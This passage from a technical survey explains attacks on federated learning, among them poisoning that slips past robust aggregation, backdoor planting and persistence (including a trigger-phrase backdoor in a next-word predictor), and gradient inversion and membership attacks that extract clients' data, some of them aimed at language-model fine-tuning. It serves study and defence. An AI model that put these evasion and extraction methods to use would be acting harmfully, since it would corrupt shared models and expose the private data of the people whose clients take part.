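The first version of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) divides by all the clients instead of only the honest ones, $(n-s)/n = 34/50 = 0.68$, which gives a $z$ of about 0.47. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviews restates the bound with only the honest clients in the denominator, which is consistent because only honest values follow the assumed distribution. At a $z$ of 0.47, about 27 honest clients' values would lie below the false value, so the median would be an honest client's value. In the first version's experiments, with 12 malicious clients out of 51, Baruch and colleagues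 shifted parameters by as much as 1.5 standard deviations, although their own formula gives about 0.6 and the corrected one 0.36. Anyone who reproduces the attack should therefore report the $z$ used as well as the attack's name.

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation matters because the standard deviation of honest gradients is often much larger than their mean. Suppose the honest values for one parameter average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Shifting the median down by $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$ turns 0.02 into −0.005, and the parameter moves the wrong way. If the standard deviation were only 0.01, the same attack would barely slow the parameter down. The published abstract of *A Little Is Enough* accordingly gives high variance between clients as the condition for the attack to succeed. Plain averaging reduces the shift from 0.25 to 0.05 standard deviations, so this attack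 mainly threatens the robust rules meant to improve on averaging.

The same update can also get past Krum, which keeps the one update closest to its neighbours. An honest update differs from the mean by about one standard deviation in each of its many parameters, while the false one differs by only a quarter of that. The false update is therefore about four times closer to the mean overall than a typical honest one, which makes Krum more likely to select it. No single value looks unusual, but the attack can be seen in the combination of ten identical updates that are all unusually close to the mean.

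Baruch and colleagues also adapted the method to backdoors. The attacker trains on backdoor examples, starting from the average honest model, with a penalty for every parameter that moves:

$$\text{loss} = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \left(\frac{w_j^{\text{new}} - w_j^{\text{old}}}{\max(z\sigma_j,\,10^{-5})}\right)^2$$

The penalty is small while a change stays within $z\sigma_j$ and grows quickly beyond it. After training, the attacker clips any parameter still outside $\mu_j \pm z\sigma_j$ to that range. The weight $\alpha$ must be large enough for the model to learn the backdoor but small enough to keep the changes inconspicuous.

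### Reversing the direction of learning

Many robust rules guarantee that their result lies within some distance of the true gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta pointed out that this isn't enough. For the loss to fall, the combined gradient must point in roughly the same direction as the true one. Formally, their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) must not be negative:

$$\langle \nabla F(w),\ \text{Aggr}(g_1, \dots, g_n) \rangle \ge 0$$

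Suppose an aggregation rule keeps its result within a distance of 1 of the true gradient. If the gradient has length 5, the result must point in roughly the right direction. Near the end of training, the gradient may have length 0.1, and a result within that distance can point in the opposite direction.

In inner-product manipulation, every malicious client sends $-\varepsilon \bar g$, the honest clients' average reversed and scaled by $\varepsilon$. The best length depends on the aggregation rule, and against the median it should be large. In Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's example, three honest clients report −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers report −4 and −2. The median is then −0.1, which is an honest client's value but has the opposite sign to the honest average.

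Krum would reject such distant values, so the attacker needs a small $\varepsilon$. Suppose six honest clients report 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all report −0.1. Krum selects −0.1 because the attackers' values are identical and two honest values lie near them. An earlier test by Krum's designers missed this weakness because their attacker, which also sent an opposite vector, made it very long.

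The two proofs in *Fall of Empires* cover a worst case, in which almost half the clients are malicious. The experiments come close to it, with 12 attackers among 25 clients for the median and 11 for Krum. Against a plain average, the arithmetic is the same as for sign flipping, so the ten attackers among 50 clients need an $\varepsilon$ above 4 to reverse it. The attackers' updates are identical and point in exactly the opposite direction to the honest average. When $\varepsilon$ is small, these updates are short, so a limit on length would not affect them.

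*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes the last two attacks in one form. The attacker sends $\bar g + \zeta a$, where $a is a harmful direction and $\zeta$ is a distance. The direction is the negative standard deviation for "A Little Is Enough" and $-\bar g$ for inner-product manipulation. With $\zeta = 1.1$, for instance, inner-product manipulation sends $-0.1\bar g$. With this form, an attacker can search for the best distance instead of fixing it in advance.

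### Attacks as optimisation problems

Fang and colleagues had the attacker solve an optimisation problem in every round. Let $s_j$ be $+1$ if parameter $j$ would rise without an attack and $-1$ if it would fall. Let $w$ be the global model that the server would compute without the attack and $w'$ the one it computes with it. The attacker chooses its false models to maximise

$$s^{T}(w - w')$$

The Fang attack's objective rewards moving each parameter against the direction in which honest training would take it. The solution depends on the aggregation rule, so the attack has different versions for different rules.

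Against Krum, the attacker sends $w_t - \lambda s$, a step of size $\lambda$ from the current global model in the wrong direction. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$, simulates Krum, and halves $\lambda$ until Krum selects the false model. The other malicious clients send nearly identical models to make Krum more likely to select it. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum adds up each model's squared distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. For the false model, 19 of those distances are close to zero, so it needs to be reasonably near only 59 honest models. Fang and colleagues add small random differences to the other malicious clients' models because exact copies would be easy to detect.

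The version against the trimmed mean works even when the server discards every false value. The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops the $m$ largest and the $m$ smallest, and averages the rest. Suppose honest training would lower a parameter, and the ten attackers all report values above the highest honest one. The server drops those ten, but it also drops the ten lowest honest values. The average of the remaining 30 of the 40 honest values is about 0.42 standard deviations above the true average if the values follow a normal distribution. "A Little Is Enough" would move the same trimmed mean by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

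That result doesn't depend on how far the false values exceed the honest ones, so the attacker keeps them close. When the attacker has full knowledge and the values are positive, it draws the false values at random between the highest honest value and twice that value. Without access to honest models, it estimates the mean and standard deviation from its own clients and draws values three to four standard deviations above the mean. The same values work against the median. A server that checked one parameter at a time would see little unusual, but each false model is extreme in nearly all its parameters at once, which is unlikely for an honest model.

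Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, fix the direction of the attack and search for the largest distance that a defence would tolerate. The false update is

$$g_{\text{mal}} = \bar g + \gamma p$$

where $p$ is one of three directions: opposite to the honest average, opposite to its signs, or the negative of the standard deviations. If the attacker knows the aggregation rule, it simulates that rule to find the best $\gamma$. Otherwise it can use either of two general limits. Min-Max requires the false update to lie no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates lie from each other:

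$$\max_i \lVert g_{\text{mal}} - g_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \lVert g_{\text{mal}} - g_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

The indices range over honest updates only. The attacker starts with a large $\gamma$, lowers it if the update exceeds the limit, raises it if the update stays within it, and halves the size of the adjustment each time.

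For example, suppose a model has two parameters and two honest clients, whose updates are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), so the attacker starts there and shifts the false update a distance $\gamma$ in the direction (−1, 0). The honest updates are 4 apart, so Min-Max allows the false update to be up to 4 from each of them. Solving $\sqrt{\gamma^2 + 2^2} = 4$ gives a $\gamma$ of about 3.46 and a false update of about (−2.46, 0). Min-Sum instead limits the sum of the squared distances from the false update to the honest ones, here to 16. Solving $2(\gamma^2 + 4) = 16$ gives a $\gamma$ of 2 and a false update of (−1, 0). With one attacker, the first coordinate of the average update is about −0.15 under Min-Max and 0.33 under Min-Sum, compared with 1 without the attack.

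Min-Sum allows the false update to lie as far from the honest average as the most distant honest update does. If all the honest updates vary by similar amounts, this allows a shift of about one standard deviation in every parameter, four times what "A Little Is Enough" allows in the example with 50 clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as the stricter of their two limits, which is true in the example above but not always. If the updates all lie on one line, Min-Max keeps the false update within the range of the honest ones, while Min-Sum may let it go beyond. Both attacks use identical copies of the false update, which are the clearest sign of these attacks.

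Zhang and colleagues misprint the formulas for three of these attacks, so anyone implementing them should take the formulas from the original papers. They give the range for "A Little Is Enough" as $\mu - z\sigma$ to $\mu - z\sigma$, when the upper end should be $\mu + z\sigma$. Their formula for inner-product manipulation multiplies $-\varepsilon$ by the sum of the honest updates instead of the average, which makes the false update 40 times longer with 40 honest clients. For Min-Sum, they set the limit to the sum of the distances between all pairs of honest updates, which is much looser than the correct limit, the largest sum of distances from any one honest update to the others. Their code may not contain these errors.

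### What an untargeted attacker has to see

| Attack | Honest clients' updates | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | Needs their mean and spread; can estimate both from its own clients | Not needed |
| Inner-product manipulation | Needs their average; its designers assume the attacker sees every honest gradient | Needed to choose between a large and a small $\varepsilon$ |
| Fang | Strongest if it sees all of them; can use its own clients' honest models instead | Needed; otherwise the attacker assumes one |
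| Min-Max and Min-Sum | Strongest if it sees all of them; can use its own clients' honest gradients instead | Not needed |
| Mimic | Needs the update of the client it copies | Not needed |

Researchers disagree about how much information the "A Little Is Enough" attack requires. Baruch and colleagues say it requires no access to honest clients' data, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr class it among attacks that assume complete knowledge of honest gradients. The algorithm takes only the malicious clients' parameters as input, but a NeurIPS reviewer noted that the evaluation did not specify how much the attackers knew.

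An attacker who estimates the mean update from only a few clients may get it wrong. With ten malicious clients, the standard error of the estimated mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32 standard deviations, which is more than the planned shift of 0.25. The false value would then land on the wrong side of the true mean in roughly a fifth of the parameters. The attack still pushes in the intended direction on average, but less reliably than an attack based on every update. If the clients' data differ, the attacker's own clients may also be unrepresentative. The Fang attack can likewise get the directions $s_j$ wrong when it estimates them from a few clients. In one test against the trimmed mean, with a fifth of the clients malicious, Fang and colleagues found that the attacker guessed 72% of the directions correctly with 50 clients and 76% with 100. Random guessing would get about half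 right.

Some later attacks are designed to work without this knowledge. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue that in earlier attacks the malicious clients' updates are consistent within a round but not across rounds. Their attack, *PoisonedFL*, keeps the false updates consistent over many rounds and uses no information about the honest clients. *XFED* (2026) removes a different requirement, that the malicious clients collude.

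### Planting a backdoor

The BadNets method plants a backdoor through training data alone. The attacker adds a trigger pattern to some images and changes their labels to a chosen one, such as "bird". The other images keep their correct labels, so the model learns to respond to the trigger instead of labelling every image "bird". Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, added the pattern to five images in each batch of 64.

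An attacker can backdoor a next-word predictor by using an ordinary phrase as the trigger. The attacker replaces the end of each training passage with a sentence such as "pasta from Astoria is delicious" and computes the loss only on the last word. The model then learns to complete the phrase with that word, while its other predictions change little. Anyone who types the phrase sets off this backdoor, whereas an attacker who uses a pixel pattern must also alter the image when the model is used.

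BadNets requires no knowledge of other clients, but in federated learning the malicious update is diluted by the many others, and later honest updates erase what remains of its effect. The distributed backdoor attack also doesn't require access to honest updates, but the attackers have to agree on which piece of the trigger each will use. They also enlarge their updates, and the extra length can make them detectable.

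### Model replacement

The enlargement comes from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who asked what a client would have to send for the server's average to equal a model of the client's choosing. In their version of federated averaging, the server samples a set of clients $S_t$ and computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i \in S_t} \left(w_{t+1}^{i} - w_t\right)$$

Here $n$ is the total number of clients and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. If $\eta$ equals $n$ divided by the number of sampled clients, the new global model is the plain average of the sampled clients' models.

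The attacker first trains a model $X$ that performs well on ordinary inputs and also contains the backdoor. Write $\tilde w$ for the model it sends and $\Delta_i$ for the change that honest client $i$ reports. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving gives

$$\tilde w - w_t = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest } i} \Delta_i$$

The attacker cannot see the honest changes, so it leaves out the last term and sends $\tilde w = w_t + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t)$. When the server combines this with the honest updates, the factor $n/\eta$ cancels $\eta/n$:

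$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{\text{honest } i} \Delta_i$$

The global model becomes $X$ plus the honest clients' combined update for that round. Early in training this update is large, because all the clients are learning the same common patterns, and it can overwrite the backdoor. Near convergence the honest clients' changes mostly reflect quirks of their local data and cancel out, so the combined update is close to zero.

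Suppose a parameter is 2.0 and the attacker wants it to be 2.1. Ten of the 100 clients, including the attacker, take part in the round, and $\eta = 1$. The attacker multiplies its intended change of 0.1 by 100 and reports a change of 10. If the nine honest changes add up to 0.02, the new value is 2.0 + 10.02/100 = 2.1002. Without the multiplication, the attacker would have moved the parameter by only 0.001.

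Model replacement assumes that the server selects the attacker's client, uses something close to a plain average, and accepts an update of any length. It also assumes that the attacker knows $n/\eta$ or can find a suitable value by raising the factor round by round and checking how well the backdoor works. A smaller factor still moves the model part of the way from $w_t$ to $X$. Half of $n/\eta$ moves it halfway, which may be enough to install the backdoor. If the server weights clients by the size of their datasets, the right factor is the inverse of the attacker's weight, as in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023). A client that overstates its number of examples can therefore use a smaller factor. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates replacement as highly effective but less realistic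 than slow poisoning over many rounds.

If the server selects several attackers in the same round, they have to divide the scaling factor among themselves. If five attackers each multiplied their change by 100, the parameter in the example would jump from 2.0 to about 2.5 instead of 2.1. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore had the attackers divide the update so that the parts added up to a single backdoored model. Each of the five uses a factor of 20 and sends a change of 2 instead of 10. Each update is then less conspicuous, but on its own it moves the model only a fifth of the way. If a defence removes three of the five, the parameter reaches 2.04. An experimenter who adds attackers in this way therefore changes both the length of each false update and the damage it can do alone.

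The main sign of the attack is the update's great length, which depends on the backdoor as well as the factor. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a factor of 80, the update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a length of 53. Changing the last word to the more common "amazing" reduced the length to 37, and changing it to "palatable" increased it to 90. Common answers and rare triggers require less change to the model.

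The attacker can also hide the length deliberately. If it knows that the server rejects updates longer than $S$, it can train $X$ first and then use the factor $S / \lVert X - w_t \rVert$. With a limit of 10 and a difference of length 0.5, the factor is 20, and under the settings in the example the model moves a fifth of the way to $X$. Against a more elaborate detector, the attacker includes evasion in the training itself:

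$$\text{loss} = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{class}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\ell_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The term $\ell_{\text{class}}$ covers ordinary and backdoor examples, and $\ell_{\text{anomaly}}$ measures how suspicious the model would look to the server's detector. The attacker needs to know what the detector measures but doesn't need to see the honest clients' updates.

In a related attack, alternating minimisation, a single client alternates between training the model to give the wrong answer and making its update look more like an honest client's. Like model replacement, this attack uses no other client's update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the attack's boosted learning rate makes the model forget other things, so the attacker has to take part in every round to keep the backdoor working.

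### Making a backdoor last

Honest clients can erase a backdoor through ordinary training, without knowing it exists. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a backdoor that depends on a single parameter. The attacker raises the parameter and then stops participating. In each later round, an honest client's training on the ordinary task may lower it again, so the chance that the backdoor survives shrinks with each round. An attacker can make the backdoor last longer by choosing inputs that honest clients seldom have or parameters that they seldom change.

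Edge-case attackers choose unusual inputs. In one example, they label pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, they take sevens from ARDIS, a collection of digits from historical Swedish documents, and label them as ones. Few honest clients have such examples, so their training gives the model little reason to correct the mistake, and main-task accuracy hardly changes. To evade a limit on length, the attacker can use projected gradient descent: whenever the model $w$ moves further than an allowed distance $\delta$ from the global model, the attacker pulls it back to

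$$w_t + \delta\,\frac{w - w_t}{\lVert w - w_t \rVert}$$

The attacker needs unusual examples and an estimate of $\delta$. Another version scales the update afterwards, as in model replacement, but this scaling makes the attack somewhat easier to detect.

Neurotoxin instead protects the backdoor by placing it in parameters that honest clients rarely change. It relies on the observation that a small share of the parameters accounts for most of the length of an honest gradient. The attacker takes the combined update from the previous round, finds the $k$% of parameters that changed most, and sets its own gradient to zero for those:

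$$g_j = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \text{ in the top } k\% \text{ of } \lvert w_t - w_{t-1} \rvert$$

The attacker then trains on the backdoor examples using only the remaining parameters. With $k = 1$, the attacker leaves 1.2 million of a model's 120 million parameters alone and may change the rest. A larger $k$ avoids more conflicts with honest clients but makes the backdoor harder to learn. In one next-word prediction test, the backdoor stayed above 50% accuracy for 67 rounds after the attacker had left, compared with about 11 for the same attack without the restriction.

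The attacker doesn't need any individual honest update, since the difference between two successive global models is enough. A bank in a cross-silo system has both models, but the owner of a phone that the server samples only once would have to get the earlier one some other way. Neurotoxin also makes the backdoor more sensitive to noise. When Zhang, Panda and colleagues had the server add a little random noise to every parameter, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted for 42% less time, compared with 26% less for the ordinary attack's. They attribute this to honest updates, which already disturb the parameters that the ordinary attack uses but barely change those that Neurotoxin uses.

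## How do privacy attacks extract information about clients' data?

A client computes its update from its data, and a privacy attacker tries to infer information about that data from the update. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) surveys what each attack requires. To reconstruct a client's images, an attacker usually needs that client's own update and the parameters it started from, so this attack is mainly available to the server. Finding out whether the data contains a particular record or property requires less information, and other clients can try it too.

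### Searching for an input with the same gradient

Under FedSGD, the server knows the parameters $w$ at which a client computed its gradient $g$. It doesn't know the client's input or label, but it can compute the gradient that any other input would have produced. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, turned this into a search. The attacker starts with random noise $x$ and a random label $y$, computes their gradient, and adjusts both to bring it closer to the observed one:

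$$\min_{x,\,y}\ \lVert \nabla_w \ell(w; x, y) - g \rVert^2$$

The search is like ordinary training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the input changes. The attacker needs the model and the client's individual gradient, but no examples of similar data. Zhu and colleagues recovered single images almost exactly, including photographs of faces. But their conditions favoured the attack. The network's parameters were random rather than trained, and they replaced its activation functions with smooth ones because the search requires the derivative of a gradient.

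An attacker can't adjust a word gradually, so to reconstruct text, Zhu and colleagues adjusted the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model, and then looked up the nearest real word for each. Within 30 iterations, the search went from random words to a nearly complete sentence inviting submissions to a conference.

The search gets easier if the attacker knows the label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the attacker can read the label from the gradient of any classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For a single example, the gradient for each output's bias equals the probability that the model gives that class, minus one if the class is correct. If the model gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for bird, the gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Only the gradient for the true label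 is negative.

### Matching direction instead of distance

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, argued that squared distance is the wrong measure for realistic networks. The length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits an example, whereas its direction reflects how the example would change the model's predictions. They therefore maximised the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two gradients:

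$$\min_{x \in [0,1]^n}\ 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w \ell(w; x, y),\, g \rangle}{\lVert \nabla_w \ell(w; x, y) \rVert\, \lVert g \rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The last term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, because natural images are mostly smooth.

Suppose the observed gradient is (3, 4). One candidate image gives (30, 40), which has the same direction but is ten times too long. Another gives (4, −3), which is at right angles to the observed gradient. Their distances from the observed gradient are 45 and about 7, so a search that minimises distance selects the second candidate, which is the wrong one. This problem matters most for trained models, whose gradients are short.

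Geiping and colleagues compared the methods on small colour images from CIFAR-10. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR) in decibels, where a higher score means the reconstruction is closer to the original. For pixel values between 0 and 1, 20 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.01 and 10 dB to 0.1.

| Method | Small network, untrained | Small network, trained | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained |
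|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, L-BFGS optimiser | 46.3 | 13.2 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| Cosine similarity, Adam optimiser | 18.0 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 14.0 |

The older method was far better on the small untrained network but failed on the much deeper, more realistic trained ResNet. The improvement came only partly from the cosine. In a separate test on a trained ResNet-18, going back to squared distance lowered the score from 20.1 to 15.1 dB, but going back to the L-BFGS optimiser lowered it to 5.1 dB. L-BFGS estimates how derivatives change from point to point, and in networks with ordinary activation functions they change abruptly.

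### When the gradient contains the input

Some layers make a search unnecessary. In a linear layer with a bias, output $i$ is $z_i = W_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $W_i$ is a row of weights. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{\partial \ell / \partial W_i}{\partial \ell / \partial b_i}$$

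If an image has three pixels, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and $\partial \ell / \partial z_i = 0.4$, the client reports a weight gradient of (0.08, 0.36, 0.20) and a bias gradient of 0.4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns the three pixels exactly. The attacker needs only one output whose gradient isn't zero.

With two images in the batch, the division returns a mixture of the two. If the other image is (0.6, 0.1, 0.5) and its derivative is 0.1, the summed gradients are (0.14, 0.37, 0.25) and 0.5. Their ratio is (0.28, 0.74, 0.50), which is 80% of the first image plus 20% of the second. But if the second image doesn't activate this neuron, it contributes nothing to the gradients, and the division recovers the first image exactly.

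Geiping and colleagues proved that an attacker can reconstruct the input through any number of fully connected layers, provided that one has a bias and the gradients don't vanish. Image classifiers usually start with convolutional layers and end with a fully connected one. Dividing the last layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients then gives the features that enter that layer, not the image, so a passive attacker still has to search for the image.

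### Batches, shared labels and local steps

The average gradient of a batch does not depend on the order of the images, so a batch of eight has 8! = 40,320 equally good solutions. Zhu and colleagues found that this made the search too slow, so they adjusted one image at a time. When Geiping and colleagues attacked a batch of 100, most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed their subject. An average score would obscure those few, even though one recognisable patient is already a breach for a hospital.

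Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, derived an upper bound on reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of pixels. The bound is weak evidence that reconstructed pictures become less recognisable as either grows. It assumes a strongly convex objective, which neural networks don't generally have, and the total error grows at that rate with the number of pixels even if the error per pixel stays the same. Their experiments, which are more convincing, show worse reconstructions for larger batches and higher resolutions.

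Images with the same label are also harder to separate because their gradients are similar. In batches of four CIFAR-10 images, Guo and colleagues measured 22.0 dB when the labels all differed and 14.0 dB when they were all the same. Geiping and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving each image in a batch a different label. Both groups assumed that the attacker knew the labels.

Under FedAvg, the server sees only the net result of several local steps. It can simulate those steps on its candidate images and compare the result with the real update if it knows the client's learning rate, batch size and number of steps. In tests on an untrained network, Geiping and colleagues reconstructed a single image as well after 100 local steps as after a few. More passes over the same batch did not protect the client either. With eight images in one batch, reconstruction quality was 16.5 dB after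 one pass and 16.6 dB after five. Splitting the eight images into batches of two lowered it to 14.7 dB.

Guo and colleagues concluded the opposite, that FedAvg resists this attack. On CIFAR-100, an attacker with full knowledge of the local settings reached between 11.5 and 15.2 dB, and one who treated the update as a single gradient stayed below 12 dB. Geiping and colleagues reached about 25 dB when the client had only one image, but their best score with several images was 16.9 dB. That is not far above 15.2 dB, although the datasets and networks differ, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful attack. The two groups also disagree about network depth. Geiping and colleagues saw little loss of quality in deeper networks, whereas Guo and colleagues got worse results from one image on ResNet-50 than from batches of 64 on ResNet-18.

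### What a dishonest server gains

A server that may alter the model doesn't have to rely on the search. It can insert a linear layer at the very start, so that the division returns the client's picture. To keep the pictures in a batch apart, the *Robbing the Fed* attack gives each neuron in this layer a different brightness cutoff. Suppose neighbouring neurons respond to images brighter than 0.3 and 0.4, and the batch contains images with brightness 0.35 and 0.45. Both images activate the first neuron, but only the brighter one activates the second. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the darker image:

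$$x = \frac{\partial \ell / \partial W_i - \partial \ell / \partial W_{i+1}}{\partial \ell / \partial b_i - \partial \ell / \partial b_{i+1}}$$

The subtraction works only if an image contributes equally to every neuron it activates, so the server gives the neurons identical outgoing weights. With 1,000 neurons and batches of 64 images, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 images exactly from a CIFAR-10 batch and 61 from an ImageNet batch, whose images are much larger. Image size and shared labels hamper the passive search but made almost no difference here.

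Local steps don't stop this attack either. In one variant, each neuron responds only within a narrow band of brightness, which keeps most images from interfering with one another as the model changes. A later attack, *LOKI*, recovered 55 of 64 images in good quality from an update that combined eight local steps.

The server can also alter only the model's parameters, not its architecture. In the *Fishing* attack, it makes the model less confident about one class, so that the gradient of an example from that class dominates the batch's gradient. The attacker then runs the ordinary search as if the batch held one image. The server can also isolate one client's update from a sum of updates by sending every other client a model whose neurons never activate. Those clients return zero gradients, so the sum equals the target client's update.

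Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because clients can detect the changes. An extra layer is easy to notice, but Geiping and colleagues made a change that they judged hard for a client to notice. They swapped two rows in the final layer, which makes the model treat one label as another, lengthens the gradients and improves the reconstruction. Detection also requires someone to check for changes. If the server's operator also writes the client software, a check in that software protects clients from an intruder at the server but not from the operator.

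### Pictures that come from the generator

Some attackers use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to limit the search to plausible pictures. The results can look convincing without revealing anything about the client's data. Guo and colleagues ran one such attack, *GGL*, with random noise in place of the client's gradient. It still produced a realistic image of the right kind, because the attacker had supplied the label and the generator had learned from similar pictures. A fair test of a reconstruction attack should include this control.

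Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, raise a similar objection to the attack by Hitaj and others, in which a malicious client learns to imitate another client's data. The imitations resemble the training images only if all members of a class look alike, as with handwritten nines or photographs of one person. For a class such as "female", the attack produces a generic face. Melis and colleagues consider privacy violated only if the attacker learns more about the training examples than about other members of their class. However, the Hitaj attack doesn't require access to anyone's individual update, so it is the reconstruction attack most readily available to a client. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues add that it still works when noise is added to protect individual records, as long as the model can learn.

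### Text and the fine-tuning of language models

The gradients of linear layers also help an attacker recover text. When several tokens (words or pieces of words) pass through a layer, each row of its weight gradient is a weighted sum of the tokens' vectors. If the batch has fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions, the attacker can discard every token in the vocabulary whose vector is not a weighted sum of those rows. The *DAGER* attack uses this principle and, according to *SOMP* (2026), reconstructs whole batches of text exactly.

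Checking every candidate takes a lot of computation when texts are long or batches are large. *SOMP* instead looks for a small set of candidates that together account for the observed gradient, and its advantage over earlier attacks is greatest for long texts and large batches. *TIGER* (2026) finds that small numerical disturbances can also make the filtering approach fail. A failed attack may therefore reflect a fragile method, so it doesn't show that clients' text is safe.

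Organisations that adapt a large language model together often train only a small addition to it. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each client freezes the original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the client shares gradients for 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In an attack by Guo and colleagues on image models fine-tuned with LoRA, a passive server still recovered low-resolution pictures, but it failed on high-resolution ones, and smaller models leaked less.

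A dishonest server can also extract more than an honest one when clients fine-tune with LoRA, because they download the original model from it. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) poisons this model and the starting values of the added LoRA matrices so that the server can calculate the clients' data directly from the gradients they share. The attack recovered text and images with high fidelity. Earlier attacks on LoRA needed either compute-intensive preparatory training on public data or fewer tokens than the rank (at a rank of 8, less than one ordinary sentence), but *MineGrad* needs neither.

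### Was this record in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, exploit the fact that training pushes the gradient for each training record towards zero. A record the model has never seen tends to have a larger gradient, even if the model classifies it correctly.

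The attacker runs the record through the model and collects each layer's gradients and outputs, the loss and the true label. It repeats this for several rounds, since the model trains on the same data repeatedly. A separate neural network then combines everything into one score. To train this network, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker half of the target's training records and some records from outside the training set. The attack may not need this much prior knowledge. In tests on finished models, a version that didn't know which of its records were in the training set did almost as well. For one network, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for the version that knew.

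The federated experiments had four participants and tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time. The scores below are for DenseNet, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | From the server | From a client |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 82.1% | 76.7% |
| Isolation | 84.3% | Not possible |
| Isolation and gradient ascent | 87.3% | Not possible |

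The server sees each participant's model, whereas a client sees only the aggregate. In gradient ascent, the attacker changes the parameters to increase the loss on the record in question:

$$w \leftarrow w + \gamma\,\nabla_w \ell(w; x, y)$$

If a participant has that record, its next local training sharply lowers the loss again; otherwise the loss stays high. In an isolation attack, the server stops sending the target the combined model and lets it continue training from its own model, so other participants' updates no longer dilute the traces of the target's data.

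Some conditions affected the scores more than these active steps did. For another image classifier, AlexNet, the passive server scored 57.4% when it observed five early rounds and 85.1% when it observed five late ones. A passive client scored 89.0% with two participants but 67.2% with five, so the attack looks much less promising when the attacker is one phone among thousands. On hospital discharge records, the passive server scored only 66.4%.

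Even 79% accuracy is less useful to an attacker than it sounds if members are rare. If one in a hundred candidate records is a member and the attack errs equally often on members and non-members, only about 4% of the records it flags will be members.

Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues describe a simpler attack, run by the server, that doesn't require any records already known to be in the training data. In very large networks, the gradients of different examples are nearly at right angles. The attacker subtracts the gradient of the record being tested from the client's update. The result is shorter than the original update if the record contributed to it, and longer if it didn't.

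### Properties unrelated to the task

Melis and colleagues showed that a model trained to recognise gender can reveal whether the people in the training photographs wear sunglasses. Gender and sunglasses are almost uncorrelated in the dataset (−0.025), so the classifier didn't have to learn about sunglasses to do its task. The attacker is an ordinary client that keeps successive copies of the global model. It subtracts one copy from the next and removes its own contribution to get the combined update of the other clients.

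The attacker also needs its own photographs, labelled by whether they show sunglasses. In each round it computes one gradient from a batch with sunglasses and one from a batch without. Once it has enough gradients, it trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds and applies the classifier to the observed updates. The attacker does not need any of the target's images, but suitable photographs may be hard to get for more specific questions. To detect a particular person, for instance, it needs other photographs of that person.

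With one attacker and one target, the classifier perfectly separated batches with sunglasses from those without. The test made this fairly easy, since half of the target's batches contained only photographs with the property. Melis and colleagues examined the model's layers to explain the leak, and found that the lower layers group images by many visible features, while only the higher layers group them by gender. The attacker can strengthen the leak by training its own copy of the model on both the main task and detecting the property, which encourages the shared model to separate data with the property from data without it.

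The attack can also reveal when a property appears in the training data. In one test, the attacker's scores for a particular face jumped as soon as a participant with photographs of that person joined. An aggregate update alone shows that a property is present but not whose data has it, but someone who knows when each participant joined could guess whose photographs they were.

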